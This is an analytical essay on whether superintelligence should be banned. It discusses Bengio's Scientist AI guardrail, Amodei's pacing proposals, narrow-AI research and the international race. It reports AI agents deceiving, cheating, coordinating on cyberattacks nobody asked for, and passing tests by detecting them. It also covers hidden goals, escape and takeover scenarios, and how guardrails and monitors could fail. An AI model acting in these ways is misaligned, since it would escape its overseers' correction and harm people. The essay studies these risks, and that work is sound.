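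Each question has one correct probability given the data, and more computing power should bring the system's answers closer to it. The designers therefore expect Scientist AI to become safer as it grows, the opposite of what Yampolskiy expects of AI in general. But the guarantee holds only with unlimited computing power. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, and they admit that it can miss a good theory. If the missing theory is the one that predicts a disaster, the system may give a confident but wrong answer.

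### A check on other systems

Bengio and his colleagues expect companies to build agents anyway, so they also want Scientist AI to work as a guardrail, a check that can block another system's actions. *AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Scientist AI first considers the plausible meanings of the safety rules, since "do no harm" can mean several things, and estimates the probability that the patch would violate at least one of them. If that probability is above a set threshold, the guardrail blocks the patch.

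The guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent may find harmful actions that the guardrail does not recognise. People would therefore need a very powerful general predictor before they could rely on it to control very powerful agents. A specialised guardrail would not be enough if the agent could act in any field.

### Specialised agents and collusion

The Scientist AI proposal accepts much of the case for specialised systems. Its designers think a protein predictor or a chess program is unlikely to have the general knowledge it would need to escape human control. They would allow specialised agents to drive cars or run laboratory robots, with their actions restricted to those jobs. A general predictor could even help build specialised systems by generating training data that covers one subject and leaves out hacking and persuasion.

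Still, they consider a system with no agency the safest kind. A specialised agent that works to keep itself running may be too limited to escape alone, but two such agents could have complementary skills. One that can break into computers might cooperate with one that can persuade people, without being programmed to, if both would get more of what they were built to pursue. A specialised agent might also find a way to build a more capable version of itself.

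Drexler is more optimistic, at least about oracles, and calls collusion among them fragile and easy to disrupt. Incidents in 2026 give some support to the worry about agents. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents coordinating towards goals that nobody had specified, including cyberattacks. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were general-purpose systems, so the attack is weak evidence that a car-driving agent and a chemistry agent would coordinate in this way. Developers can also reduce the risk by giving specialised agents no way to communicate.

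### What exists so far

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. Reports of its initial funding range from $30 million to $40 million. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes him as saying the aim was to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading models. In September 2026 Canada promised C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

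Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, beginning with the guardrail. The 2025 plan was to build an early guardrail by adapting an existing language model, which would give weaker assurances than a system trained from scratch. The full design is harder to build. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) treats Scientist AI as the most complete framework for safety by design, but notes that such approaches usually depart from the standard way of training leading models. Scientist AI's designers wrote in 2025 that researchers had tried the necessary methods only on short theories in particular fields.

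The main product so far is a mathematical argument. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They group all possible predictors by their training score. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training can raise that share. Then

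probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous (*R*), and training raised that share at most a thousandfold (*C*), the probability of training a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that *R* is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to understate harm consistently across many answers, and that *C* is small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody can measure *R* or *C* for a system that does not exist yet.

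The result also applies only to harms that require many coordinated errors, or very large ones. It excludes honest mistakes, misuse, and agents that people build on top of the predictor. Leaving out honest mistakes is a serious omission in a debate about irreversible harm, because one wrong answer about a new virus might be enough to cause it.

### Steering events through answers

A system that only answers questions still affects the world, because people act on the answers. An oracle trained to be as accurate as possible over many years could score well by giving answers that made the world more predictable. Even an oracle with no such incentive can make forecasts that come true because people believe them. If a forecast that a bank will fail would start a run on it, and a forecast that it is sound would prevent one, either forecast would be accurate, and the oracle's choice would determine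 whether the bank failed.

Scientist AI would therefore never be trained on the effects of its own answers. It would also be asked what would happen if nobody saw the answer. This prevents self-fulfilling forecasts, but it makes the answers less useful to the bank's managers, who want to know what will happen when people do read the forecast. A second copy of the system could check whether releasing an answer would do harm.

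The 2026 paper tests the idea on a simple example. A number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The forecast influences the step, so any forecast between 25 and 75 percent comes true. A predictor could choose among these forecasts to push the number towards a target, say +10. The paper shows that a predictor which treats up and down alike cannot do so from every starting point, because it would have to push equally hard towards −10 from the mirror-image positions. But such a predictor could still keep pulling the number back to zero. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave open how much protection the symmetry would give in more realistic settings.

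This objection shows that an oracle can have influence without taking actions, and Yampolskiy made a similar point in 2021. But it gives no reason to think the influence would serve a goal. An honest forecaster with no aims can cause a bank run, but has no reason to cause one and then hide the evidence. The remaining danger is considerable, like that of a very influential newspaper, but much easier to correct than the danger from an adversary.

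### Turning a predictor into an agent

Added software can turn a predictor into an agent, just as it can with a chatbot. A short program queries the predictor for what a skilled agent would do next to achieve some goal, carries out the predicted action, adds the result to the next query, and repeats. The loop supplies the goals, memory and actions that the designers left out. Bengio and colleagues describe this procedure themselves, and warn that someone might do it by accident.

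Bengio and his colleagues propose that another copy of Scientist AI should screen questions and refuse dangerous ones. This can protect a service running on the company's own machines, but someone who steals the weights can delete the screen. Bengio and his colleagues accept that technical measures will not be enough, and also call for laws and treaties.

This is a more serious problem than the influence of a system's answers. A general predictor run in a loop would be a general agent, whereas AlphaFold would still only predict protein structures. Limiting what a system knows is therefore a more durable protection than limiting what it does, at least once the owner no longer controls every copy of the weights.

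Commercial pressure aside, agents may also turn out to be more capable than predictors. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. They also suggest that developers who run out of good data could train systems on data the systems generate by interacting with simulations and the real world. If they are right, the most consequential systems may well be agents, and a predictor that learned only from a fixed body of data could fall behind. Scientist AI would instead generate imaginary cases from its world model, but nobody has shown that this works at the scale of the leading models. If it fell behind the agents it was checking, it would be much less useful as a guardrail.

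Bengio and his colleagues do not rule out agents permanently. They want Scientist AI to help people find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible, and they say such an agent might be necessary to defend against a rogue system.

### Undoing a deployment, and where a ban would fall

A general predictor that works as its designers intend would be easy to switch off, because it would have no projects under way and no goals that would give it a reason to resist. This answers the claim that nobody could withdraw a general superintelligence, but only if the system has no goals. Developers would need good evidence of that before deployment, since a system with hidden goals might behave well during tests.

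Stopping the system would not undo what people had done with its answers. A general predictor could give dangerous advice in far more fields than a specialised one, so there might be more harm to repair. Its weights would also be more dangerous if they leaked.

If companies released powerful agents because Scientist AI was acting as their guardrail, nobody could safely withdraw it without stopping the agents too. A fault in Scientist AI might then be hard to correct even if it never resisted correction. The 2026 safety argument also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. That is true when a laboratory asks about a new compound, but it may be false once a hospital or power grid depends on the reply.

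A ban on superintelligence would cover a sufficiently capable Scientist AI even if it never took an action. Yampolskiy's rule against training on all available data would stop it much earlier. Aguirre would permit it as a general oracle, with major precautions. Bengio's argument suggests that a ban based only on generality would prohibit one of the safer ways to use general knowledge, and might prevent people from building a guardrail strong enough for the agents that escaped the ban.

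A ban based on agency would allow the predictor and prohibit the loop. It would fit the danger more closely than a ban based on generality, but it would be harder to enforce, because training a leading model takes a large data centre, while people can write the loop in private.

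## Two cases against a ban: gradual development and ordinary technology

Bengio and Drexler would change the kind of general system that developers build. The leading AI companies mostly intend to keep building general-purpose agents, and they argue that superintelligence, if it comes, will arrive in steps small enough to correct. Other opponents of a ban deny that AI will ever cross a threshold and stop being an ordinary technology. These critics think the idea of superintelligence is confused, so an argument that works against the companies, which take the idea seriously, may not work against the critics.

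### Learning from each release

OpenAI releases a system, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies what it learns to the next one, an approach it calls iterative deployment. In 2019 it published GPT-2, an early text generator, in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it looked for signs of misuse. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump, which developers could prepare for only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

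Releases are informative because a company's own testers try only a small part of what millions of users will try. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor mention Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers had evidently not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Users found the fault within days, it did little harm, and Microsoft easily corrected it by limiting the length of conversations. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its worst failure should be only slightly worse, and developers can deal with that too.

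Gradual development works only if developers have time to study each model before they build the next, and if the faults of one model resemble those of its successor. Some people building the most capable systems now doubt that they have enough time.

### Amodei's case for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and gave two reasons. AI had begun to help build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and this had made progress drastically faster since the summer. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet.

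Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when many people first called for one. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive anyone significantly, so he compares studying their alignment then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes an extra year or two of study before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with China.

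Within days, the heads of several rival companies agreed with Amodei, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Altman also promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. None of this amounts to support for a ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants AI's benefits, does not want authoritarian states to build it first, and believes people can build it safely.

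The November essay proposes laws requiring developers to assess risks before they train a model or use it internally. The government or licensed outsiders would also test the model. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) adds that the authorities could block a model they judged unsafe. The most original proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a powerful new model to help build its successors. Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait would keep AI-assisted AI development from accelerating out of control and give people time to study each model.

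However fast AI became at research, a 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year in which each model helped to build the next. A 60-day wait would allow six, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow 26. The rule would prevent the most extreme scenario, in which models replace one another every few days. But a single generation could still be a very large improvement, and the company's staff and older models could keep working between generations.

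InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes another of Amodei's proposals, under which the authorities could stop a company from training or deploying a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. This is the most faithful version of the gradual approach, because it makes each step depend on what developers have learned from the previous one. It also requires somebody to measure both capabilities and safeguards. In ChinaTalk's podcast episode *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. Common Dreams reports a more damaging objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They say that scientists cannot reliably determine how dangerous a model might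 become, so approving models one at a time could simply legitimise dangerous work.

Someone must also decide whether a step was small enough. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei agrees that voluntary promises are not enough. But Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which works on AI law, says that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. However, Anthropic did postpone the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. This is real evidence that a leading developer can hold back a step, but weak evidence that it would do so for a year or two, which would cost far more.

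### Whether lessons carry over

Even if developers got the time they need, they would still be studying systems that people can correct in order to learn how to handle one that might resist correction. Every success so far has depended on the developer being able to notice a fault, switch the model off and retrain it. A system that could hide its faults or copy itself elsewhere would defeat this procedure. Success in correcting earlier models would therefore be weak evidence that developers could correct the first one able to stop them.

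A critic could use Amodei's comparison with bacteria against him. If researchers could learn little about deceptive agents from the models of 2023 because those models were too weak, the same may be true of superintelligence and the models of 2026. Amodei could reply that today's models already deceive people, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can study the relevant behaviour in a mild form. This is a good reply, because doctors learn a great deal about severe diseases from mild cases. But it would fail if a more capable system deceived people by methods that weaker systems never used, and nobody knows whether that will happen.

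Yampolskiy argues that correcting models may make later faults harder to find. In a Triggernometry interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that developers change or delete models that fail a test and keep those that pass, which he compared to natural selection. Some models pass because they behave well, and others because they can tell when they are being tested. Each round of correction removes only the faults that testers can see, so improving results could mean either that the models are getting safer or that they are getting better at tests. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help somewhat, because they would examine the training process as well as the finished model. Better methods for looking inside a network would help more. Without such methods, the gradual approach relies on behaviour, which a deceptive system would control.

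Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe AI is possible, or how he would discover that it wasn't. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, is less confident than Amodei. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes him as writing that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Gradual development doesn't need a complete plan at the start, because developers are meant to work one out along the way. But like OpenAI's capability thresholds, it depends on people recognising the last safe step in time, and Amodei hasn't explained how they would.

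### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think there is a last safe step to recognise. They expect AI to spread about as slowly as electricity did. They separate inventing new methods, such as language models, from building useful products and from the much longer process of people and organisations adopting those products. The news is mostly about methods, but they argue that most of the benefits and harms come with adoption.

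Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric one. The gains came when they rebuilt whole factories around production lines, trained workers differently and gave them more autonomy. AI has met similar delays. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. (Those figures predate the agents of 2026.)

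Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who has not yet noticed the infection. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators make them more cautious still. Dangerous mistakes also slow development. A program can learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, partly because engineers could not let them learn by crashing.

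Narayanan and Kapoor's case against a ban on superintelligence also depends on a distinction between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to change the world around it. A system gets power largely because people give it access to money, machines or authority. A model might be able to run a bank better than any banker, but it cannot make loans until a bank lets it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may keep rising indefinitely, but they want people to stop capability from turning into power by giving systems as few permissions as possible, monitoring what they do and building in automatic cut-offs. Stock exchanges adopted new cut-offs of this kind after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Many people who worry about superintelligence assume that a capable enough system will get power anyway, so they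 try to make sure it has good aims.

For harms that aren't prevented, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing a society to limit damage and recover from it. A hospital that can switch to paper records can keep working through a software failure, whether or not AI caused it. They think drastic restrictions would be worse than useless if AI is a normal technology, because limiting AI to a few organisations would concentrate power, reduce competition and leave fewer people able to find and correct faults.

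Slow adoption does give people time to withdraw many AI products, but it is a poor guide to harms that need no adoption. A company has to reorganise its work before it benefits from an AI accountant, but an agent can break into its computers without any such change. The essay places risks mainly in deployment, yet the Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of technological pessimism see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They add that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, and that new risks usually resemble old ones. On this view the incident was a serious security failure of a familiar kind. That may be right, but the incident still shows that an AI system can gain some power that nobody meant to give it.

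Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to assign probabilities to others. Most houses never burn down, but people still buy fire insurance. To show that a ban is unnecessary, they would need to argue that an uncontrollable system is extremely unlikely, rather than only that it isn't the most likely result. Their argument that a ban would do harm doesn't have this gap, because it concerns harms that would occur in the median outcome.

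### Doubts about the idea of superintelligence

In 2026 the magazine Persuasion published a reply to Andrea Miotti, a campaigner who had called for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. The writer, who has decades of experience in computing, rejects Miotti's assumptions. The writer argues that intelligence is a collection of different skills, not a quantity that a machine could have more of than a person. Programs have also been writing and improving other programs since the first compilers, which translate a programmer's instructions into code that a machine can run, and the writer argues that improvement levels off in practice.

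The point about intelligence is fair, and it means the word "superintelligence" is less precise than it sounds. But the worry remains, because particular skills, such as breaking into computers and persuading people, would be enough to make a system hard to stop. The history of compilers is less relevant. A compiler carries out a design that a person has chosen, whereas recursive self-improvement would mean AI finding better designs itself. That improvement would presumably level off somewhere, but nothing in the argument shows that this would happen near human ability.

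The reply's better point is that a ban would sacrifice benefits. An AI that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it, and better AI could help people deal with climate change or an approaching asteroid. Yampolskiy would assign each of these jobs to a specialised system, so the point is strong only if specialised systems can't do them.

In her 2023 *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, recalled fears that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The particle accelerator, near Geneva, did not do so, and she thinks it would have been wrong to halt the research. But physicists had an independent reason for confidence, because cosmic rays with even greater energy had been striking the Earth for billions of years without destroying it.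 There is no comparable natural record for superintelligence.

Omaar did not want politicians to ignore the possibility of AGI. She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life, to develop tests for AGI, watch for its arrival and plan what to do next. This is a sensible precaution if people can still act after AGI is detected. Otherwise, the institute would have to warn them before anyone built the system, because a test that detects AGI only once it exists would come too late.

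### The debate between Ball and Tegmark

In late 2025 Tegmark debated Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan. The Future of Life Institute had just called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* has the transcript.

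Ball's main objection was that nobody could write the law. He described a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, greatly accelerated several sciences, including AI research, and reasoned about law better than any lawyer. He expects such a system by about 2030 and doesn't expect it to pose the dangers that worry Tegmark, but most definitions of superintelligence strict enough to be useful would forbid it. He predicted that lawmakers would permit the next model and ban the one after only because it sounded frightening. He also argued that researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do this, and that group might gain a dangerous monopoly.

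Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. It could list the harms that society will not accept and require a company to show independent experts that its system is unlikely enough to cause them, as regulators already do with medicines. His example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. A ban on drugs that cause missing limbs would not have stopped the next drug, which might damage the kidneys, so regulators ask for evidence about every side effect. Tegmark said that thalidomide had injured more than 100,000 American babies. It actually injured roughly 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them American, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to approve it. This history supports his case for approval before sale better than his own version does.

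Ball noted that Tegmark was now defending a licensing system rather than a ban. He thought licensing had limits too. Aviation regulators, he said, ask manufacturers for specific facts, such as the composition of a turbine blade, and regulate how parts makers manage risk. They do not ask for proof that an aircraft will never crash, because nobody can prove a negative. Tegmark agreed, and said that an AI company could likewise meet a general safety target in whatever way it liked.

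Neither analogy quite fits. Engineers can relate a turbine blade's composition to the chance that it will crack, but nobody can yet relate a measurable property of a neural network to the chance that people will lose control of it. Doctors can use trials to learn what a drug does without understanding how it works, but a drug trial can harm only the people who take part. If Yampolskiy is right that a superintelligence could escape during a test, testing it would be as dangerous as releasing it. Tegmark's standards would work well for systems that people can test safely, but they would probably amount to a ban on superintelligence, because no company could produce the evidence.

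Ball moved somewhat closer to Tegmark's position the next year. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (2026), he wrote that markets and lawsuits often handle catastrophic risks poorly, and that these risks often need deliberate regulation. He had also feared that a visible scare would push politicians into rules much stricter than he thinks necessary. Much of his disagreement with Tegmark is about how likely a catastrophe is. During the debate he put the chance at 0.01 percent, though he later said he had made the number up on the spot and did not take the concept seriously.

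### "Others will build it anyway"

Ball also doubted that countries would agree to a ban, and a ban in one country might only give another the lead. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and signed the institute's statement, admitted this was a real risk. Amodei has the same worry, so he wants to deny China advanced chips while American companies slow down.

When an interviewer put the argument to Yampolskiy in April 2026, he called it "the dumbest argument ever" and compared it to killing one's friends because somebody else might do it first. When pressed, he accepted that it makes sense in the short term, because while AI remains a tool below human level, the country with smarter drones will win battles. Once AI becomes generally superintelligent, he said, it no longer matters who built it, because nobody will control it. He also suspects that China would stop if the United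 States signalled that it was not entering an arms race.

Whether this answer works depends on how likely people are to lose control. Suppose a rival country building superintelligence alone has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, and a race raises this to 20 percent because both sides cut corners. Score victory for one's own country as 1, loss of control as 0, and victory for the rival as *r*. Staying out then has an expected score of 0.9*r*. Joining the race, with an even chance of winning it, has an expected score of 0.4 + 0.4*r*. Racing scores higher whenever *r* is less than 0.8, so a government that fears its rival will race even though this doubles the chance of disaster. If loss of control is certain, both choices score 0 and there is no reason to race. Yampolskiy's answer follows from his estimate of the risk, but it will not persuade a government that thinks the risk is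 moderate.

An agreement that neither side will build superintelligence avoids both losing control and losing the race, which is why Yampolskiy and Tegmark put their hopes in one. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a mathematical model of such races by researchers at the university KU Leuven and Tegmark's institute. In one version, the leading country pauses while the country behind rushes to overtake it. In the model, this ends when the country behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not when its supply of chips is cut off. The result favours Yampolskiy's approach to China over Amodei's, although it depends on the model's assumptions.

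The political evidence is mixed. The head of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, signed the statement calling for a prohibition, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. But President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly.

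Checking compliance with an agreement would also be hard. The New Indian Express compares the problem to the nuclear test ban of 1963, which covered explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Amodei's speed limit would be harder to verify than a ban on very large training runs, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure a rate of self-improvement.

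### If a capable system could not be withdrawn

Amodei would have to stop relying on learning from mistakes once mistakes became permanent. Before anyone trained a system that could make such mistakes, he would need good evidence that people could still correct it, and a record of correcting weaker systems would not be enough. Without that evidence, his promise to stop would apply, and his position would be close to the conditional bans of Aguirre and Tegmark. He could still argue that gradual development had been right up to that point, and that nothing so far justifies a permanent ban.

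How much Narayanan and Kapoor would have to concede depends on why people could not withdraw the system. If it was resisting them, it would have power that no institution had chosen to give it. Limits on deployment would have failed, and resilience would be of little use against an ongoing harm. Narayanan and Kapoor would then have to accept limits on what developers may build, which they now regard as drastic. They would have to concede much less if people could not withdraw the system because hospitals and power grids depended on it. No modern country could give up electricity either, and governments deal with its dangers through regulation and backup supplies.

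## Whether specialised systems can deliver what general ones promise

People would lose little from a ban on superintelligence if specialised systems could supply most of what they want from AI. Yampolskiy is sure that they can. When the host of The Great Simplification (2026) asked whether people could just stop at the simpler tools, Yampolskiy replied that "not doing things is very easy". But developers may be unable to build some specialised systems without starting from a general one, or they may build them and lose their customers to general systems that do more.

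### Chess, weather and proteins

Specialised systems are probably furthest ahead in chess. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2,882 is the highest any human has achieved. Stockfish, a free chess engine, is rated above 3,600 on computer chess lists, though the human and computer scales do not match exactly. In August 2025, eight general-purpose language models played a knockout tournament on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for AI competitions. OpenAI's o3 won, and Carlsen, who was commentating, put its strength at about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. That is more than 2,000 points below Stockfish, though newer models are much more capable in general.

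Weather forecasters traditionally simulate the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers. Google DeepMind's GenCast, which *Nature* published in December 2024, learned instead from forty years of reconstructed past weather. It was more accurate than the European forecasting centre's best system on 97 percent of 1,320 measures, and it produces a 15-day forecast in about eight minutes on one chip. The European centre has run its own AI model alongside its physics simulation since February 2025. Researchers generally compare these models with physics simulations and with each other, and have little reason to include chatbots, which normally look up someone else's forecast.

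In protein structure, AlphaFold's main competitors are other specialised predictors, many of which build on it. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also covers DNA, RNA and small drug-like molecules.

All three fields have plenty of data in a single format, a clear score, and answers that depend on little outside the field. A chess engine would not play better if it were also trained on French history. Yampolskiy's premise holds in these fields, and people could get better forecasts without waiting for a superintelligence.

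### Mathematics

Mathematics also looked like a field for specialised systems in early 2024. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, trained entirely on about 100 million machine-generated examples, solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, close to the average for a human gold medallist. That July, an improved version and a second system, AlphaProof, together solved four of the six problems in that year's Olympiad, scoring 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while human contestants had nine hours for all six.

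AlphaProof was less specialised than it looked. It had practised on Lean problems that a version of Gemini, Google's general model, produced by translating about a million problems from ordinary language.

A year later, general models did better. An advanced version of Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points, enough for gold. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary English within the contestants' time limit. Google had given its model extra training in mathematics, so it was not a pure generalist. Aristotle, a specialised prover from the company Harmonic that writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five problems that summer.

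By late 2026, general models were attempting research. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof about the equations of fluid flow, a proposed proof in Lean of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture (which concerns how far quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones), and hundreds of manuscripts that an OpenAI model generated in one batch. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in October and warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Lean is a narrow proof checker that does not learn, and these claims would be much harder to believe without it.

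The leading mathematical systems of 2026 are general-purpose. This may be because mathematics needs general knowledge. It may also be because companies have put most of their money into general models, and nobody has announced a model trained on mathematics alone with a comparable budget.

### Learning a skill from narrow data

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) tested whether a network can always learn a narrow skill from examples of that skill alone. Tegmark supports specialised AI, so he was looking for weak points in his own position.

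They used an artificial task in which a network receives a row of 64 zeros and ones and has to determine whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even. The network has to learn which positions count. Four extra digits act as switches, each with its own four positions. If one switch is on, the network has to give the answer for that switch's four positions, and if all four are on, for all 16 positions together.

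The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined one. Within two billion examples, 27 of the 40 had learned the combined task, usually within the first 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, with the same limit, and none learned it.

The number of possible answers helps to explain this. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that has found 15 of the 16 right positions still does no better than a coin toss. A network that also practises the simple tasks can learn four small answers in its first layer and combine them in its second. The study also found that networks with two hidden layers learned the combined task much faster than networks with one, which fits this explanation. It is not the whole explanation, because networks with one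 hidden layer also benefited from the mixture, and 19 of those 40 learned the combined task without a second layer to combine the answers.

Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived, and they point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text. With most real skills, a learner gets some credit before everything is right. The experiment's "broad" training also covered only the building blocks of the skill itself, and included nothing as unrelated as advertising is to mathematics. The result is a good reason to teach a mathematical system arithmetic before algebra, but a developer could do that and still have a specialised system. The result would count against Yampolskiy's premise only if the building blocks of some valuable skill were spread across everything people know. That may well be true of running a company, but it seems less likely for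 designing a battery.

### Cutting a specialist out of a general model

If a skill does need broad training, developers could train a general model and then remove everything except that skill. The usual method is pruning, which deletes some of the neurons, or small units, that make up the network. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of tasks and tried to keep one combined task while removing the other. They measured how much deleting each neuron changed the error on the wanted task, and deleted the neurons with the smallest effect first.

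Pruning away an unwanted skill would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. But ordinary training rewards correct answers and does not reward keeping skills separate, so one neuron may contribute to several. Even after the researchers had pruned the networks as heavily as the wanted task allowed, a little retraining often restored part of the unwanted skill. The amount restored varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

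The researchers got a better result by changing the training score. They trained the networks further on the wanted task alone, to minimise

error on the wanted task + *λ* × Σ √(sum of the squares of one neuron's weights)

where Σ adds up the square roots for all the neurons, and *λ* sets how much they count. Every neuron now has a cost, so training shrinks the ones that the wanted task can do without. In the example they report in detail, the researchers could not bring back the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

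They also tried pruning on more realistic tasks, including recognising only the even digits in a standard collection of handwritten numbers and predicting Python code with a version of Llama, Meta's freely available language model, with about a billion weights. They compared pruning with training a small network from scratch and with distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Pruning followed by some retraining gave the best results on both tasks. A pruned model needed much less data than alternatives of the same size to reach a given accuracy on Python. But after retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as choosing them carefully, so Llama does not seem to have a separate set of Python neurons that one could keep.

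The study tested the pruned language models only on Python, so it does not show whether they had lost their other abilities. This matters little to a company that wants a cheap coding assistant, but it leaves a regulator unable to tell whether the assistant can still write a phishing email.

Pruning also requires a general model to start from. If Yampolskiy's rule against training on all the data became law, developers could still prune old models such as Llama, but they could not train better ones to prune. The looser rules that Aguirre and Tegmark propose would leave developers more models to prune. Even so, a pruned model starts with only the skill the original model had. To make a superhuman specialist this way, developers might need a general model that is already superhuman in that field, or they would have to train the specialist much further after pruning.

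Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a general model's intelligence is a large collection of separate skills or closer to a single method of thinking that the model applies to everything. They cannot answer this. If the skills are separate, it should be possible to extract one of them, but if the model relies on something closer to a single method, specialised systems may never match general ones at the hardest work.

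### Whether specialists are better engineering

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) expect specialised systems to outperform general ones for technical reasons. LeCun, one of the co-authors, disagrees with Yampolskiy about catastrophic risk, so this support for specialised systems does not come from safety concerns.

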